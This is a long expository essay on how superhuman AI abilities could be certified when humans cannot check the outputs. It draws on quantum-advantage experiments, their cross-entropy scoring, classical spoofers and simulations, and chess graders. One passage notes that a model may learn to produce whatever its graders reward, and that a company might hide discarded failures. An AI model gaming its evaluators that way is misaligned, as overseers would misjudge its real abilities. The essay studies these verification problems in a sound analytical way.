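# Certifying Superhuman AI Abilities When Outputs Cannot Be Checked: Lessons from Quantum Advantage

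## What would it take to certify an ability that no human can check?

To certify an ability is to give other people good reason to believe that a person or machine has it. This was long a minor problem with computers, because people could inspect their output. In 2019, physicists at Google said they had achieved quantum advantage, meaning that their quantum computer, which exploits the quantum behaviour of matter, had performed a defined task that no existing classical (ordinary) computer could perform in practical time. No classical computer could fully check the result in practical time either. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, with people in the place of the classical computers. Developers say their systems exceed human ability at tasks where no human can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and others have to decide whether to believe them.

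Policy proposals already depend on the answer. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, which would require a way to measure capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would sit and who would check that companies kept to it. Perplexity is a proxy, a quantity that people can measure and use in place of one that they cannot. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. It leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning,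 which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so a model could presumably become much better at science while its perplexity stayed the same.

### Four claims in one

"This AI exceeds human ability at task T" contains at least four claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

Someone has to define T. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman at persuading people to donate five dollars but worse than humans at persuading anyone to join a monastery. We can't say whether that system is "superhuman at persuasion" until someone specifies which action counts and whether the audience knows it is talking to a machine.

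The outputs have to be correct. For many tasks this is where the trouble lies, and most of what follows concerns it.

Certifying an ability as superhuman requires showing that the best humans do worse, but people often quote the human baseline carelessly. A reader's comment on *Superhuman isn't well specified* corrects one such figure, for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Paid online workers average about 76% on the test's training questions and about 64% on its evaluation questions. An AI that scored 70% on the evaluation questions would therefore beat the average worker, but would appear to do worse if a writer compared it with the training figure. Even the correct figure describes the average online worker, who is far from the best human. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in physics. It uses the word "pseudoadvantage" for a quantum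 method that seems to beat every classical one until someone finds a clever classical method that everyone had overlooked.

Finally, the result has to hold beyond the instances shown. A developer who gives a model a thousand problems and publishes the twenty best answers has provided evidence about only those twenty. Huang and colleagues say an advantage has typicality if it covers a substantial fraction of the problems that matter in practice. They give an example from physics that lacks it. Theorists believe that classical computers cannot feasibly predict certain simple properties of the hardest quantum systems, yet classical computers can do so for most generic ones. A further obstacle with AI is that nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the usual statistical measures infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, so they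 cannot predict the difficulty of a question that no one has yet solved.

### Why a direct check can fail

A direct check determines whether an output is correct by examining the output itself, with a feasible amount of work. In factoring, for example, finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. If the product has 600 digits, no known classical method can feasibly find the primes, but checking them still takes one multiplication. The examiner need not trust whoever produced the factors or the method they used. Mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step, have much the same advantage.

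Many tasks have no easy check, and sometimes checking takes as much work as doing the task. Google's experiment used random circuit sampling, which means running a randomly chosen quantum program and returning strings of bits with the probabilities that the program defines. Almost any single string is a possible result, so an examiner can only test whether the strings come up with the right frequencies. That test requires the ideal probabilities, which classical computers supposedly cannot compute. Real quantum machines also make errors, and Hangleiter (2026) explains in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that a classical computer can save effort when it imitates such a machine, because the imitation can be inexact too. Grading the output still requires the exact probabilities, so with the best method available, grading takes more work than imitating.

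In other cases, the correct answer can be confirmed only later. David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* considers an AI that finds cancer on scans where no human can see any. The hospital records these findings as false alarms, so the AI scores worse than a less able diagnostician. A year later, some of those patients have a cancer that doctors can diagnose. Going back to the old scans would show that the AI had been right about them, but Manheim doubts that anyone would do so.

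Certification is harder when correctness depends on the judgement of experts who are weaker than the system they judge. Manheim imagines an AI that recommends a treatment doctors consider harmful but that would work better than theirs. The doctors reject it, no patient receives it, and nobody learns that it would have worked better. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists science, strategy, law and medicine as fields in which people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work. Medicine may belong on that list only in part, because a clinical trial measures how patients fare whatever doctors think of the treatment, though somebody has to be willing to run it.

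Sometimes outsiders cannot check an output because the claimant withholds it. If a company's model discovered how to break a cipher that banks rely on, the company would have good reasons to keep the method secret. Outsiders would then have only the company's announcement, even though checking the method might take a minute.

These difficulties are starting to affect routine AI testing. In about five years, mathematics tests for language models went from school arithmetic to research questions that take experts days. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe where this leads as a "post-comprehension regime". It begins when people lose at least one of four abilities: writing questions hard enough for the best models, confirming a proposed reference answer, evaluating an answer as a whole, or telling a truly difficult question from a badly posed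 one. Even then, a reader who could never certify a 50-page proof can often decide whether one particular step follows from the step before it. If the step fails, the proof as written is wrong. If nobody finds a bad step, the proof has withstood scrutiny but has not been shown to be correct.

### Grandmasters as graders

Manheim's main example is chess, where we know how events turned out. In 1970 a program called Mac Hack VI played decently and won some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. One obvious way to measure its successors would have been for grandmasters to grade their moves. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, ranking the programs roughly by their real strength. In the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Ten years later every leading program was stronger than the best human,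 and the grades would have been meaningless. No one could have told from the grades alone when they stopped tracking strength.

Chess programs can also be ranked by playing one another, because the rules determine who has won whether or not any person understands why. These games still ranked programs long after human opinion stopped being useful. According to Manheim, they also show that programs became wildly better than the best people roughly a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers now use chess programs to grade human play, estimating the quality of each move, as Stafford describes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*.

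This instrument is usually missing outside competitive games. In a written contest, the best humans and the best AI systems may both get full marks, and a perfect score doesn't measure how much further either could have gone. Driverless cars can be judged by their accidents, and Manheim counts them as superhumanly safe. But they keep to the speed limit, so no one knows whether they would stay safer than human drivers at speeds no human could manage.

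Some evidence from chess suggests that a weaker grader can still be useful. The researchers Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a program called Crafty to rank fourteen world champions by how far their moves fell short of the program's choices, although Crafty was arguably weaker than some of the champions. ChessBase's *Computers choose* defends the method on the grounds that the program evaluated more than 37,000 positions, so small occasional errors cancel out. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* counters that the ability of an inferior program to rank its betters is "counterintuitive and needs to be justified", and adds that the ranking changed with how many moves ahead the program looked. It also points out that a quiet player tends to score better on this measure than one who deliberately steers the game into difficult positions, even when the difficult positions win. Averaging can't remove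 this error, because it reduces a grader's random slips but not its consistent failure to recognise certain kinds of good move. A much stronger player may well make many such moves, so I think Manheim's conclusion is more secure for large gaps in ability than for small ones.

### What a quantum computer was supposed to show

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measurement turns the qubit into an ordinary 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, a measurement gives 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, one for each of the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. In general, n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so the 53 qubits of Google's machine have about nine quadrillion.

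A quantum circuit is the program: a sequence of elementary operations on one or two qubits at a time, each of which alters the amplitudes. For a circuit C that starts with every qubit at 0, the probability of measuring the string x at the end is

p_C(x) = |⟨x|C|0⟩|²

where the expression between the bars is the final amplitude of x. Amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so contributions that reach the same string by different routes can cancel. A string that receives +0.5 by one route and −0.5 by another never appears. Hangleiter identifies this cancellation as the reason why the output probabilities are so hard to compute.

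The machine's owner cannot read out the amplitudes either. One measurement of n qubits yields one string of n bits and does not show the steps that produced it. Huang and colleagues cite Holevo's bound, a theorem that no measurement can reliably extract more than about n bits of information from n qubits.

Classical simulation means reproducing a quantum computer's output on an ordinary computer. The simplest method stores every amplitude and updates all of them after each operation. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 53 qubits would need about 144 million gigabytes of memory, and each further qubit doubles the amount. Cleverer methods exist, but for circuits of this kind, all known methods still need steeply more computing resources as the circuits grow.

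Factoring would have been a far better demonstration because anyone could have checked the result. A quantum method for factoring has existed since the 1990s, but it needs many more qubits and many fewer errors than the machines of 2019 had. Physicists therefore looked for the smallest computation that tolerated noise and was still very hard for a classical computer. A random circuit suited them because it has no pattern for a classical program to exploit. Hangleiter admits that the choice may seem unfair and calls the task nearly useless. The task is still well defined, with a circuit as its input and correctly distributed strings as its output.

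Hangleiter sets three criteria for quantum advantage:

1. The machine solves a task specified in advance, and its operators program it for the particular input.
2. The gap between quantum and classical solution times grows disproportionately, ideally exponentially, as the problem gets larger.
3. No classical machine of the day can solve the task that the quantum computer actually solved.

The first criterion excludes physical systems that are merely hard to predict. A cup of coffee doesn't qualify, even though no computer can forecast every swirl in it, because nobody has programmed it. The other two criteria must be applied together. If growth were the only test, an experiment with five qubits would count, though any laptop can simulate it. A claim based only on present practice would last only until somebody wrote a better classical program. Even with criteria this explicit, experts disagree.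 When Hangleiter informally polled researchers in the field, fewer than half seemed to believe that anyone had achieved quantum advantage.

### Whom the test has to withstand

Computer scientists treat such a test as an exchange between a prover, who makes the claim, and a weaker verifier, who tests it. The test is complete if an honest prover with the ability passes, and sound if a prover without the ability fails, except with small probability. Asking for the factors of a 600-digit number is a sound test if the verifier chooses the number. A prover who chooses the number could pass without being able to factor it, by multiplying two large primes and then giving them as the answer.

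Soundness therefore depends on what the prover is free to do, and Hangleiter separates two assumptions. With a trusted experimenter, the verifier accepts that the reported measurements took place and asks only whether the machine worked. Physicists ordinarily assume this, on the view that nature is not trying to fool them. With an untrusted prover (Hangleiter's "untrusted quantum server"), the verifier assumes that the other side may have done anything to pass, as a cryptographer would when buying time on a distant machine that might not be quantum. Hangleiter describes efficient checks that work only with a trusted experimenter, because they would expose a faulty quantum computer but a swindler could easily invent data that passes them.

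For AI, the trusted experimenter is a company that outsiders believe when it reports that the model produced the answers unaided and in the stated number of attempts. An untrusted prover might have had human experts repair the answers, or discarded a thousand failures. The model can also be a prover, which has no close parallel in physics. Even when a company reports honestly, its model may have learned to produce whatever its graders reward.

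In certifying both superhuman AI and quantum advantage, the verifier lacks the ability under test, and the obvious way to check the work is to have that ability. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), written at Google's quantum laboratory, argues that a computation nobody can check has no practical use, because if a fake output passes without detectable loss, faking it is easier than building the machine. For simulations of physical systems, the paper accepts a lower standard, under which a second quantum computer obtains the same answer or an experiment on nature confirms it. Random circuit sampling does not meet even this standard, because two flawless machines running the same 53-qubit circuit would almost never return the same string.

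## How was quantum advantage scored, and how could the score be faked?

On 23 October 2019, Google announced that its quantum processor Sycamore had performed random circuit sampling beyond the practical reach of any classical computer. The circuits ran on 53 qubits arranged in a grid. In each cycle, the machine applied a randomly chosen operation, or gate, to every qubit and then a fixed type of gate to pairs of neighbours. The circuits had a depth of 20, meaning 20 of these cycles. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Sycamore returned a million strings in 200 seconds with an estimated fidelity of 0.2%. Google estimated that Summit, a leading supercomputer of the time, would need 10,000 years for the same job.

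Fidelity measures how closely the quantum state that a machine prepares matches the intended one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fidelity of 0.002 is low because one error is usually enough to ruin a whole string. Hangleiter puts the error rates at about 0.6% for each two-qubit gate and 4% for the final measurement of each qubit. With 53 qubits, the measurements alone would leave only about 11% of runs free of error (0.96^53), and every circuit also had more than a thousand gates, so roughly one run in 500 was free of error. A machine that produced pure noise would have a fidelity of about 2^−53, or one part in nine quadrillion, so 0.002 was far above noise if it was real.

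The 10,000-year estimate also depended on the fidelity. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (Google AI Quantum and collaborators, 2019) estimated that classical sampling at a fidelity of 0.001 would take 5,000 years on a million processor cores, and that the time would grow in proportion to the fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.002, it would take 10,000 years. If Google had overstated the fidelity, it would have overstated the advantage by the same factor.

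### The cross-entropy score

Google graded the strings in bulk, using the cross-entropy score, or XEB:

XEB = 2^n × (mean ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1

The circuit C defines an ideal probability, p_C(x), for each string x. Its average over all 2^n possible strings is 1/2^n, so the score measures how much more likely the returned strings are than an average string.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit gives the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 the ideal probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Three machines that behave differently would score as follows:

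| Behaviour | Mean ideal probability | XEB |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0 |
| Samples honestly | 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345 | 4 × 0.345 − 1 = 0.38 |
| Always returns 00 | 0.50 | 4 × 0.50 − 1 = 1.0 |

The machine that always prints 00 scores 1.0 without performing the task, which is higher than the 0.38 scored by the machine that performs it perfectly.

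An honest machine scores higher on large random circuits, where a few strings have several times the average probability and many have almost none. Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, calculate that the strings from a perfect machine then have twice the average probability, which makes the score 1. The loophole remains, because by the same statistics the likeliest string of a 53-qubit circuit should have about 37 times the average probability, and a machine that returned only that string would score about 36. Aaronson and Gunn analyse a version of the test in which all the strings must differ, but a cheat could still return a list of the likeliest ones. The test seemed protected because the cheat would first have to find those strings.

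Google had a good reason to use the score anyway. If a machine returns a correct sample in a fraction F of its runs and a random string in the rest, its expected score is F × 1 + (1 − F) × 0, which is F. On that assumption XEB equals fidelity, so physicists can use it as a proxy that requires only the output strings and their ideal probabilities. The score also responds to small faults. On circuits small enough to simulate, Google's team scored Sycamore's strings against a version of the circuit with one wrong gate inserted, and the score fell almost a hundredfold.

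Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, point out that physicists used XEB both to estimate the fidelity of a machine they assumed was actually running the circuit and to provide evidence that no classical computer could have produced the strings. Being reliable for the first use does not guarantee that XEB is reliable for the second.

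### How many strings a low score requires

A score of 0.002 is hard to distinguish from chance with only a few strings. On a large random circuit, the ideal probabilities of the strings vary by about as much as their average, so a single string estimates the score with a random error of about 1. Averaging over N strings reduces the error to about 1/√N. Keeping the error no larger than the score F therefore takes at least 1/F² strings, which is 250,000 for a score of 0.002.

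Even that number is too few to be convincing, since guessing would reach 0.002 about one time in six. Reducing the error to a fifth of the score, a common standard in physics, takes 25 times as many strings, or about six million. Google collected 30 million, three million from each of ten circuits, which reduced the random error to about 0.00018. The measured score was 0.00224, twelve times as large. The machine's performance also drifted over the hours, and allowing for this raised the total uncertainty to 0.00021. In a stricter test than comparing the score with zero, the team rejected a fidelity of 0.001 or less, the level for which it had estimated 5,000 years of classical computation, at six standard deviations.

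The number of strings needed grows with the inverse square of the score, so a tenfold drop in fidelity requires a hundred times as many strings, and the method soon stops working as machines get noisier. Fidelity falls exponentially with the number of gates, so without lower error rates, no feasible experiment could detect the signal from a much larger circuit.

### Scoring circuits that nobody could simulate

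In 2019 nobody could calculate the ideal probabilities for a 53-qubit circuit of depth 20, so Google's team measured the score of 0.00224 on circuits it had altered to make them easier to simulate.

The team used several substitutes. It ran smaller circuits, for which classical computers could still calculate everything. It also ran "patch" circuits, in which it removed every two-qubit gate along a line through the grid. The two halves then never interacted, so the team could score each one separately and multiply the results. Scoring a patch circuit takes little computation, but a good score is weak evidence that the two halves work properly together. For the main estimate, the team used "elided" circuits, in which it removed only some of the gates along the line, all from the early cycles. The halves still became entangled, meaning that neither half's quantum state could be fully described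 without the other. Simulating these circuits took a lot of computation but was possible.

On circuits of up to 38 qubits, the team could compare elided and patch circuits with the full circuits. The ratio of the elided score to the full score averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 5%. Patch scores were typically within about 5% of the full score, and within 10% in the worst case. The team also predicted fidelity without running a large circuit. If errors occur independently, a circuit's fidelity should equal the product of (1 − error rate) over all its gates and measurements. This product agreed with the measured scores of patch circuits to within 10–20%.

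Hangleiter calls the resulting evidence a "proxy of a proxy" because the score of an easier circuit stood in for the XEB of the hard one, which stood in for the hard circuit's fidelity. Later experiments have used other proxies in the same way. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, ran a circuit forwards and then in reverse, and measured how often the machine returned to its starting state. Any one of these methods could mislead, but Hangleiter argues that they have different starting points and arrive at the same number, so if that number were wrong, their errors would all have to coincide.

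The missing calculation eventually became possible for Google's 2019 experiment. In *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) computed the exact ideal probability of each of three million strings that Sycamore had produced at full size. Their program saved work by storing intermediate results that many strings shared. It ran for 8.5 days on 107,520 processors of a Chinese Sunway supercomputer and cost about 1.5 million yuan. The score was 0.00191, with an uncertainty of 0.00058, compared with Google's estimate of 0.00224.

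This is good support for the extrapolation, but it is less precise than the agreement of the two figures suggests. With three million strings, the result is a little over three standard errors above zero and could not by itself exclude a fidelity of 0.001. The calculation also shows that grading can be much harder than imitation. Imitating a million strings at a fidelity of 0.002 takes about as much computation as producing 2,000 perfect ones. Liu and colleagues needed three million exact probabilities, which they estimated to be 1,500 times the work of imitation. By the time anyone could grade the 2019 strings, other groups had found classical ways to produce strings as good. Liu and colleagues wrote that a newer experiment with 70 qubits was probably beyond their reach.

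### What samples alone cannot establish

The machine that always returned 00 had a high XEB, so a high XEB does not show that the strings come from the right distribution. Even a better test of this kind would have limits.

An impostor could sort all 2^n strings into pairs of nearly equal probability, discard one string from each pair at random, and give its share of the probability to the other. Half the strings would then never appear, yet the impostor's XEB would match that of a perfect machine. Even a verifier who knows every ideal probability can't detect the fake until the sample contains two strings from the same pair, which takes on the order of 2^(n/2) strings. That is around 100 million for 53 qubits and around a quadrillion for 100 qubits. Hangleiter cites a general theorem, from earlier work with three colleagues, that any test using only samples needs exponentially many of them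 to certify that a distribution like this one is close to the target. More computing power does not help, because a smaller sample doesn't contain the necessary information.

Daniel Stilck França and Raul García-Patrón found a different obstacle, the verifier's computing time. They imagined a contest between the owner of a quantum computer and a sceptic. The sceptic proposes a classical imitation of the machine, and the owner has to answer with a test that tells the two apart. Suppose that, for random circuits, the owner can always find such a test that runs quickly on a classical computer. The sceptic can then use each test to correct the imitation, shifting probability towards the strings that score higher on the test. After a modest number of rounds, the imitation is so close that no test can separate it from the machine. The sceptic then has a fast classical simulation, so the machine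 has no quantum advantage.

The same problem arises with the simpler task of telling a random circuit's output from uniform guessing. Anyone with a fast test for that could generate random strings, run the test on each and return only those that scored best. XEB avoids this problem because it is so slow to compute that neither a spoofer nor the verifier can run it on strings from a full-size circuit.

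### The case that faking would be hard

Spoofing a test means scoring well on it without the ability it is meant to show. For XEB, it means getting a high score without simulating the circuit. In 2019, Aaronson and Gunn tried to show that no fast classical program could do this. Nobody knows how to prove this outright, so they derived it from an assumption about a more basic problem.

The problem is to estimate the probability that a random n-qubit circuit returns one particular string, such as all zeros. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit can always answer 1/2^n. Aaronson and Gunn assumed that no fast classical program can reduce the mean squared error of this answer by even a fraction of about 1/2^n, which for 53 qubits is one part in nine quadrillion. They called this the Linear Cross-Entropy Quantum Threshold Assumption, or XQUATH.

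Their proof turns any spoofer into a program that breaks the assumption:

1. Take the circuit whose all-zeros probability is wanted, and choose a random string z.
2. Wherever z has a 1, add a gate at the end of the circuit that swaps 0 and 1. The disguised circuit now returns z exactly as often as the original returned all zeros.
3. Run the spoofer on the disguised circuit and see whether z is among its strings.
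4. If it is, answer with a number slightly above 1/2^n. If not, answer 1/2^n.

The disguised circuit looks like any other random circuit, so the spoofer cannot identify the string that matters. A good score means that the spoofer's strings have above-average probabilities, so when z is among them, the higher answer is more accurate on average. z turns up very rarely, but often enough for this method to beat the trivial answer by the tiny margin that XQUATH rules out.

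If XQUATH were true, XEB would be much harder to fake than the two-qubit example suggests, because any fast way of faking the score would also be a way of estimating the circuit's probabilities. Aaronson and Gunn called the assumption "quite strong" and listed whether it is true among their open problems.

### Cutting the circuit into pieces

Programs that simulate only parts of a circuit can fake the score. Boaz Barak, Chi-Ning Chou and Xun Gao began with shallow circuits, in which only a few gates can influence each output bit. Gao, Barak, Chou and others extended the idea to circuits like Google's. Their program leaves out the gates that cross a line through the grid, which splits the circuit into separate pieces. For Google's Sycamore chip, it simulates two pieces of at most 27 qubits each, which fit on one graphics processor.

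Google's team had cut its circuits in the same way to make patch circuits, but it ran them on the quantum machine and scored the output strings against the cut circuits themselves. Gao and colleagues instead simulate the cut circuit classically and submit the resulting strings as answers to the full circuit.

One might expect these strings to be worthless, because the pieces ignore each other. The way XEB combines separate groups of qubits explains why they are not. For two groups that don't interact, with scores χ₁ and χ₂, the joint score is

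(1 + χ₁)(1 + χ₂) − 1

while the joint fidelity is the product F₁F₂. If the strings for one group are perfect and those for the other are pure guesses, the joint score is (1 + 1)(1 + 0) − 1, which is 1, and that is full marks. The fidelity is almost zero. Ten separate groups with a score and a fidelity of 0.01 each would together score about 0.10, with a fidelity of 10^−20. In a real random circuit the gates across the line do matter, and the more cycles there are, the more of this unearned score they remove. After 20 cycles some of it is still there.

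The program then adds the trick from the two-qubit example. It has computed the probabilities for each piece, so it can return only the most likely strings. This raises the score further, because the most likely strings of the cut circuit tend to be somewhat more likely than average in the full circuit too.

Gao and colleagues compared the results with three experiments, one by Google and two by the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC):

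| | Google, 53 qubits, depth 20 | USTC, 56 qubits, depth 20 | USTC, 60 qubits, depth 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum machine's XEB | 0.00224 | 0.000662 | 0.000366 |
| Spoofer's XEB | 0.000185 | 0.0000818 | 0.00000775 |
| Spoofer's share of the machine's score | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| Spoofer's running time | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 1.5 s |

By the published estimate, a supercomputer would need 48,000 years for the largest of these experiments. The spoofer's scores are averages over many circuits and may vary between circuits by as much as the average itself. Gao and colleagues also had to model one detail of the gates that depended on the hardware in the real experiments. Even so, a program running for about a second obtained a noticeable fraction of a score that was supposed to require a faithful simulation.

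The result also appears to refute XQUATH, at least for some kinds of circuit. Gao and colleagues show that a spoofer's average score is exactly the fraction by which it improves on the trivial estimate. That fraction shrinks as the circuit gets deeper, but it doesn't shrink with every added qubit as 1/2^n does. On Sycamore's circuits it was about one part in 5,000, whereas XQUATH had ruled out an improvement of even one part in nine quadrillion. Aaronson and Gunn's proof is still valid, but it assumes XQUATH, so it doesn't rule out spoofing on circuits for which XQUATH is false.

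### The noise threshold

Classical spoofers work because XEB can be high even when fidelity is low. The same could happen in a noisy quantum computer, so even an honest experimenter who estimates fidelity from XEB might report too high a value.

Ware, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking*, worked out when this happens. Let ε be the error rate per qubit in each layer of gates, and N the number of qubits. Each layer multiplies fidelity by about e^(−εN) at any noise level. XEB shrinks at the same rate only while εN is below a critical value. Above that value, XEB abruptly switches to shrinking at a fixed rate, which extra noise doesn't change.

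Two kinds of agreement with the ideal output contribute to XEB. The first comes from runs in which every qubit stays correct, and an error anywhere can destroy it. The second comes from small groups of qubits that still carry a trace of the correct output while the rest are noise. This second contribution fades at a rate that depends on the circuit's design, but the total noise hardly affects it because so few qubits are involved. These small groups add little to fidelity, which requires all the qubits to be correct together. When noise is low, the first contribution dominates and XEB tracks fidelity. When noise is high, the first contribution fades so fast that only the second remains.

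The critical value depends on which qubits interact and through what gates. If any qubit can interact with any other and the two-qubit gates are completely random, it is about 0.92. With the most favourable gates, it is about 1.1 in that layout and about 0.69 for qubits in a line. Suppose εN is 2 in a machine whose critical value is 0.92. After eight layers, the fidelity would be about e^(−16), or one ten-millionth, while the XEB would be about e^(−7.3), or 0.0007, ignoring constant factors. A few million strings would be enough to detect that score, but anyone who took it for the fidelity would overestimate the fidelity by a factor of several thousand.

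Google's 2019 machine was close enough to the threshold for this to matter. Hangleiter, who co-wrote the Ware paper, places it at the boundary and says that Google checked that its later experiment was well below. Gao and colleagues were less worried about the early machines and expected their scores to overstate fidelity by only a few per cent. Both judgements assume that errors are independent and evenly spread across the circuit. Errors that cluster in one place act like a spoofer's cut, and Gao and colleagues warn that a match between the score and the gate-by-gate prediction cannot exclude them. Experimenters have to test for them separately, and the supplements to these experiments include many pages on measuring the noise.

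### Spoofers against machines

The spoofer's score and an honest machine's score both fall exponentially with circuit depth, so which is higher depends on which falls faster. For circuits like Google's and USTC's, Hangleiter gives decay rates per layer of 0.4 to 0.5 for the best fast spoofers and 0.2 to 0.4 for the experiments. Over 20 layers, a spoofer with a rate of 0.45 would score about 0.0001, close to what Gao and colleagues obtained, and an experiment with a rate of 0.3 would score about 0.0025, close to what Google obtained.

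The quantum machines are ahead of the spoofer, but adding qubits alone won't keep them ahead. A machine's decay rate is roughly its error rate per qubit multiplied by its number of qubits. If Google had doubled the number of qubits without lowering the error rate, the decay rate would have risen from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the spoofer would have won. Extra qubits therefore help against a spoofer only if the error rate falls at least as fast as the number of qubits rises, although some researchers had argued before this work that 60 or 70 qubits would be enough to stay ahead of classical imitators. So far, error rates have fallen fast enough. The error rate of two-qubit gates went from about 0.6% in 2019 to 0.4% in later superconducting machines, and to 0.15% or lower in Quantinuum's.

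Spoofing therefore showed that XEB cannot serve as a certificate without other evidence. A graphics processor can fool a verifier who receives only strings and accepts any score clearly above zero. But spoofing did not refute Google's 2019 result. The spoofer's score was 8% of Sycamore's and far below Google's own threshold of 0.001, and with 30 million strings it would have been about as large as the random error. Spoofing also did not show that random circuit sampling is easy, because the spoofer's strings follow the wrong distribution. It gave no reason to think that Sycamore had used a similar method, since the spoofer has to place its "errors" along a line and Sycamore's errors appeared to be spread across the chip.

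Hangleiter would settle the matter by defining the task more strictly. The machine would have to prepare a state of some minimum fidelity and be able to measure it in any of several ways chosen afterwards. The known spoofers fail this test because their states have almost no fidelity. But the verifier must then trust that a quantum state existed at all, and Hangleiter concedes that the original papers did not describe the task this way.

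For a verifier who does not extend that trust, the value of the score depends on how good spoofers can become. Gao and colleagues chose their cuts in the simplest way and expect better choices to score higher. Hangleiter conjectures that no fast classical program can beat a certain decay rate, but that a quantum machine with low enough noise can. Nobody has proved that this limit exists or shown that today's machines beat it.

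## What happened to the claims when rivals improved their classical methods?

Spoofers raised their scores without performing the task. Other groups tried to perform the task itself on ordinary computers, and several succeeded. Every claim of quantum advantage depends on an estimate of how long the best classical method would take, and the most famous estimate was wrong by a factor of millions.

| Claim | Classical estimate at the time | Classical results since |
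|---|---|---|
| Google, random circuits, 53 qubits (2019) | 10,000 years | 15 hours in 2021, later minutes |
| Boson sampling, several experiments | Varied | All simulated except one from 2025 |
| IBM, simulated magnets, 127 qubits (2023) | More memory than any computer has | Seconds on a laptop for short circuits; no agreed answer for the longest |
| D-Wave, simulated magnets (March 2025) | Nearly a million years | Matched or beaten on three of four lattice types, but not at the largest sizes |
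| Q-CTRL, electrons on a chain | 3,000 times slower than the quantum run | 36 times slower (June 2026) |
| Google, USTC and Quantinuum, random circuits, 56 to 98 qubits (2021 onwards) | Out of reach | None simulated, though USTC's first may be feasible |

### From 10,000 years to 15 hours

Google's estimate of 10,000 years was for one classical method. IBM, which also builds quantum computers, replied almost immediately that the supercomputer Summit could do the job in about two and a half days if it stored the amplitudes on its hard disks as well as in memory. Nobody tried this, since it would have used the whole machine.

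*Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) describes two improvements. One group found an order for the calculation that took much less computing, which cut the estimate for Summit to 195 days. Another then produced a million strings in five days on 60 graphics processors (GPUs), with an XEB of 0.739, about 330 times Sycamore's. These strings passed the test, but they were correlated, with many bits in common, so the group had not quite done Google's task, which requires independent strings.

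In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) generated a million independent strings for Google's hardest circuits in 15 hours on 512 GPUs, with an estimated fidelity of 0.0037, higher than Sycamore's. Sycamore was still faster, at 200 seconds, but they estimated that a top supercomputer could ideally finish in a few dozen seconds. Another team later cut the time to minutes with 1,432 GPUs.

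Sycamore's errors made this possible. The amplitude of a string is a sum over a huge number of routes through the circuit. Pan and colleagues cut eight connections in their calculation, and each cut discarded half of the remaining routes, so they added up only one route in 256. That reduced the fidelity to about 1/256, or 0.0039, and smaller shortcuts lowered it to 0.0037. If Sycamore had been nearly perfect, they would have had to add up nearly all the routes.

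Boson sampling claims did worse. In these experiments, physicists send photons through a network of beam splitters and record where they come out. Many photons get lost, and a simulator can exploit the losses much as Pan and colleagues exploited faulty gates. Hangleiter counts every boson sampling experiment as simulated except one from 2025. He also considers the experiments weaker evidence to begin with, because the field never settled on a single benchmark or repeated essentially the same experiment at larger sizes.

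### Compressing a quantum state

The claims by IBM, D-Wave and Q-CTRL weakened for a different reason. Their machines simulated physical systems whose quantum states turned out to be compressible.

A full list of the amplitudes of 50 qubits has about a quadrillion entries. If the qubits were independent, 50 small tables would be enough, one for each qubit. A tensor network lies between these extremes. It has one table for each qubit and connections between the tables, which have to be wider the more entangled the qubits are. For 50 qubits in a line and connections of width 64, the tables hold about 400,000 numbers. At full entanglement the width would have to be about 34 million, and the network would be no smaller than the original list. Random circuits come close to full entanglement, so Pan and colleagues used a tensor network only to organise their sum.

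IBM claimed in 2023 that its 127-qubit processor had simulated an array of tiny magnets more accurately than the best approximate classical methods could. Its team had tested only a few of those methods, including tensor networks that did not follow the chip's layout. Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute built a network that did, and combined it with belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. In this algorithm, each table of numbers in the network receives a short summary of the rest of the network from each neighbour and treats the summaries as independent. The result is exact if the network has no loops, and IBM's chip has few short ones. Kshetrimayum and colleagues report that a laptop took under ten seconds and was more accurate than the quantum processor. On IBM's longest circuits, however, the classical methods disagree with one another over part of the range,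 and nobody knows which is right.

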